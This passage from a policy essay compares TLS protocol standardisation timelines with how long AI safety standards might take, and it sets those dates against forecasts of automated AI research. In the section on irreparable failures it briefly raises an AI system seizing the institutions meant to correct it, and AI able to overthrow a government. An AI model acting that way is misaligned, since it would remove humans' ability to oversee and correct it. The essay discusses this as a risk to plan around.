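The projection depends as much on the starting date chosen as on the protocol used for comparison. Work on the EU's risk management standard began in April 2024. If it takes as long as TLS 1.3 did, it will come out in August 2028, eight months after the EU's rules for high-risk systems first apply. It will probably be ready sooner, because the draft has already been through public comment.

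A standard for the behaviour of the most capable models might well take longer than TLS 1.3 did. Its committee would have no earlier version to revise, whereas the TLS 1.3 working group had nearly twenty years of experience with older versions when it published its first draft. NIST's post-quantum competition is a closer match because it began without an agreed design, but even NIST knew what it wanted the winning algorithms to do.

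#### Why the retirement times matter less

Each banned version of SSL and TLS was banned roughly 15 to 22 years after its release. An AI safety standard released in April 2031 that lasted as long would be allowed until between 2046 and 2053.

The slow retirement of TLS 1.0 would be a poor guide for many AI systems. TLS 1.0 stayed in use because it ran on millions of servers and phones whose owners had to replace it themselves. When a company runs a model in its own data centres, customers connect to it over the internet, so the company can replace the model for everyone at once. This may annoy customers who have built products around the old model, but the company doesn't need to update their equipment.

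A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't make people delete their copies. An AI system inside a medical scanner may also stay in service for as long as the scanner does. If a standard depends on security features in chips, the old chips have to leave service too.

An outdated standard can also outlast the models it was written for. Laws and contracts that name a particular AI test may all need amending once the test is outdated, just as the IETF had to change 84 documents when it banned TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

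### How AI differs from a protocol

Five differences seem most likely to change the times. The table shows which measures each one shortens or lengthens.

| Difference | Shortens | Lengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has agreed what safe behaviour is | – | Writing, repair |
| Systems change every few months | Repair, retirement | Writing |
| There are few leading developers | Adoption, repair | Possibly writing |
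| Nothing automatically refuses an unsafe system | – | Adoption, lingering use |
| Some failures may be impossible to repair | – | Writing |

The designers of TLS had a short, definite list of protections to provide, but researchers had no formal definition of security that fitted the TLS handshake until 2012, seventeen years after SSL 2. There isn't yet an agreed list for AI models, even an informal one. A committee can still write rules about record-keeping, but to set a pass mark for behaviour it has to agree on what the mark should measure. Repairs also take longer, because a developer may be unable to tell whether a change has made the model safer or has only taught it to pass the test.

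Tests go out of date quickly when models change quickly. If a developer released a new model every four months, it would release thirteen in the time the IETF took to write TLS 1.3. A test that was hard for the first might be trivial for the last, so the committee would have to keep rewriting its draft. Frequent releases also let the developer correct a fault in the next model a few months later. But every new model needs a new check, and Common Criteria evaluations of ordinary software had the same problem with new versions.

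The small number of AI developers is the best reason to expect fast adoption. Gekker and colleagues describe AI development as concentrated in a few private laboratories. TLS 1.3 spread quickly because a few companies ran both browsers and busy websites, and a rule about how developers test their models could similarly cover most users once four or five companies followed it.

A rule for the organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and employers, would spread much more slowly than a rule for developers because there are so many of them. Gekker and colleagues point out that even when a security fix exists, problems with distribution, integration, cost and an organisation's capacity can delay or prevent its adoption. Having few developers could make a standard either faster or slower to write, because a committee has fewer companies to persuade but each refusal matters more.

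An AI system that fails a safety standard keeps working because nothing like a browser's refusal to connect stops it, and its customers may never find out about the failure. The last few developers might therefore put off adopting the standard indefinitely unless a government or a large customer refuses to deal with them. Adoption will also be harder to measure because there is no quick scan to confirm what companies say about their compliance.

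The last and most serious difference is that some AI failures might be impossible to repair. Repair time is a useful measure only if the repair comes soon enough to limit the damage. After Heartbleed, website operators could install a patch and replace their keys, though they could not take back stolen passwords. A company whose hiring software treats applicants unfairly can correct the software and reconsider the applications. But if an AI system had taken control of the institutions that were supposed to correct it, a patch would not help.

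Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a leading safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most capable models until security and alignment are ready.

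If even a small part of that risk is real, it would be unacceptable to improve AI safety standards the way TLS was improved, by correcting flaws after release. For irreversible failures, all the flaws would have to be corrected before release, so the standards would take longer to write.

### Could AI speed up the work?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any n greater than 2. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proof largely on its own in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced 13 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and proved 29,500 smaller theorems along the way. A computer scientist had proposed the project about twenty years earlier, and a group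 of mathematicians had been working on it since 2024.

Formal analysis of a protocol is similar work, and the IETF has too few specialists to analyse every proposed change to TLS. If AI wrote the proofs, the IETF could probably analyse them all.

Claude also had advantages that someone writing an AI safety standard would lack. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. A proof had existed since 1995, and Claude followed an exposition from that year, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof. Lean then checked every step. For AI behaviour, somebody first has to state precisely what should be proved.

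The philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar point about mathematics in general, where he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, adds that AI companies mainly want models that score better, so solving well-defined problems is even more useful to them than to mathematicians. This is a good argument about AI research but a weaker one about safety standards, because much of the difficulty in setting standards is deciding what to measure.

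Even instant analysis wouldn't have saved the IETF much time. Removing the ten-week pause for cryptographic review of TLS 1.3 would move the illustrative date only from April to February 2031. AI could also have written the workaround for faulty firewalls faster, but somebody would still have had to run the trials on real users.

#### Waiting and disagreeing

Reaching agreement in a committee involves a lot of waiting. One reviewer of the revised TLS 1.3 text never replied, but an AI reviewer would have replied the same day. If the IETF let AI systems check drafts and suggest answers to comments, a minor update might take months instead of nearly six years.

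Real disagreement is harder to shorten. A formal analysis did not settle the TLS working group's dispute over post-quantum key exchange, because people still disagreed about the risk. Similarly, AI could estimate how many qualified applicants a hiring system would wrongly reject, but few people today would accept its decision about how many is too many.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles to adding security later, such as the cost of rewriting software, from economic ones, such as the lack of any reward for going first. AI reduces the practical obstacles to deployment, but the economic ones would remain. AI could update old programs that nobody has had time to maintain. Had this been possible earlier, fewer systems would have kept using TLS 1.0 long after newer versions came out. But Bucknall and colleagues note that people who are used to the price of an insecure product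 may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have bought it had the cheaper version never existed.

*What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk about AI and jobs, argues that organisations take decades to restructure themselves around a new technology, which is the last stage of its spread, and that for AI this stage hasn't really begun even in software engineering. This fits what happened with older technologies. But if AI becomes able to do the restructuring as well, we may not learn much from the older cases.

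With TLS, a working attack often came nine years or more after the first warning. Attackers can use AI too, which may shorten that gap to days. Defenders would lose those years to fix the flaw, but they could also no longer ignore a warning on the grounds that no working attack exists.

### How the dates compare with AI forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says it would work under human supervision, and that people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. The date is a company's goal for its own product, not an independent forecast, but OpenAI reported meeting its previous goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

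Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027. Part of the evidence is how much AI companies already rely on AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

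Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up AI research. Kokotajlo thinks better models will probably speed it up so much that AI soon surpasses human experts, even without many more chips. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to be confident in it.

The table shows where a standard written at the pace of TLS 1.3 would fall. The people in it forecast different things, so different dates do not by themselves mean that they disagree.

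| Who | What they expect or aim for | When | A standard published in April 2031 would come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Over three years later |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | Goal of March 2028 | Three years later |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | At least a year later |
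| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | About nine years earlier |

If Erdil's median is right, even a standard developed at the post-quantum pace would be published more than five years before full automation. But Erdil also gives a chance of around 20% that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, though at one point in the conversation he says 10 to 20%. In that case, such AI would arrive more than two years before the standard.

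The shorter forecasts leave very little time. March 2028 is 15 months after December 2026, and the only past cases that took less time were SSL 2, which had serious flaws, and the EU code of practice, which has some vague terms. If OpenAI meets its goal, the first automated researcher will probably work under existing rules or rules written in a hurry.

Forecasts about AI can also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but after about three months of watching AI progress and debating it, he expected it sooner. Perhaps that was the right response to remarkable results in mathematics, but a disappointing year could push his forecast back again. Governments and companies can also influence when superintelligence arrives. A pause of the kind Christiano wants would give standards committees more time, though it wouldn't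 speed up their work.

### The case against the comparison

The history of TLS may be a bad guide to AI for reasons more basic than the five differences. One is that the dates show how long people took, which is often much longer than the work needed. TLS 1.2 went years without a successor in draft, yet the IETF fixed the renegotiation flaw in three months. A serious AI accident might create similar urgency, which would make the average time for a European standard irrelevant.

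The standards also differ in purpose. Bucknall and colleagues compare internet protocols with protocols for AI agents because both connect different systems, and so become more valuable as more people use them. They still call the analogy imperfect, because internet protocols came out of decades of publicly funded research, while companies built the agent protocols in months. A safety standard for AI models doesn't connect systems, so the analogy with TLS is weaker still.

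AI itself may also change how long standards take. The past timelines come from a period when people did nearly all the drafting, testing and arguing. Using them to estimate a date in 2031 assumes that this will still be true then. If Patel or Kokotajlo is right, it won't be, and the past timelines would be useless just when a delay could do the most harm. They are most reliable if AI develops slowly, in which case a late standard matters less.

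The comparison could also be too optimistic. People have timed TLS because it succeeded. Two in five of the curriculum projects that Kahneman's colleague remembered were never finished. Standards for AI behaviour could also go unfinished if nobody finds a way to define or test that behaviour, in which case any forecast date, including 2031, would be wrong.

These objections make any particular year in the table too unreliable to plan around. They apply less to the explanations for why TLS took so long. Website operators who feared losing visitors would have been just as slow to switch off TLS 1.0 even if an AI had written TLS 1.2 in an afternoon.
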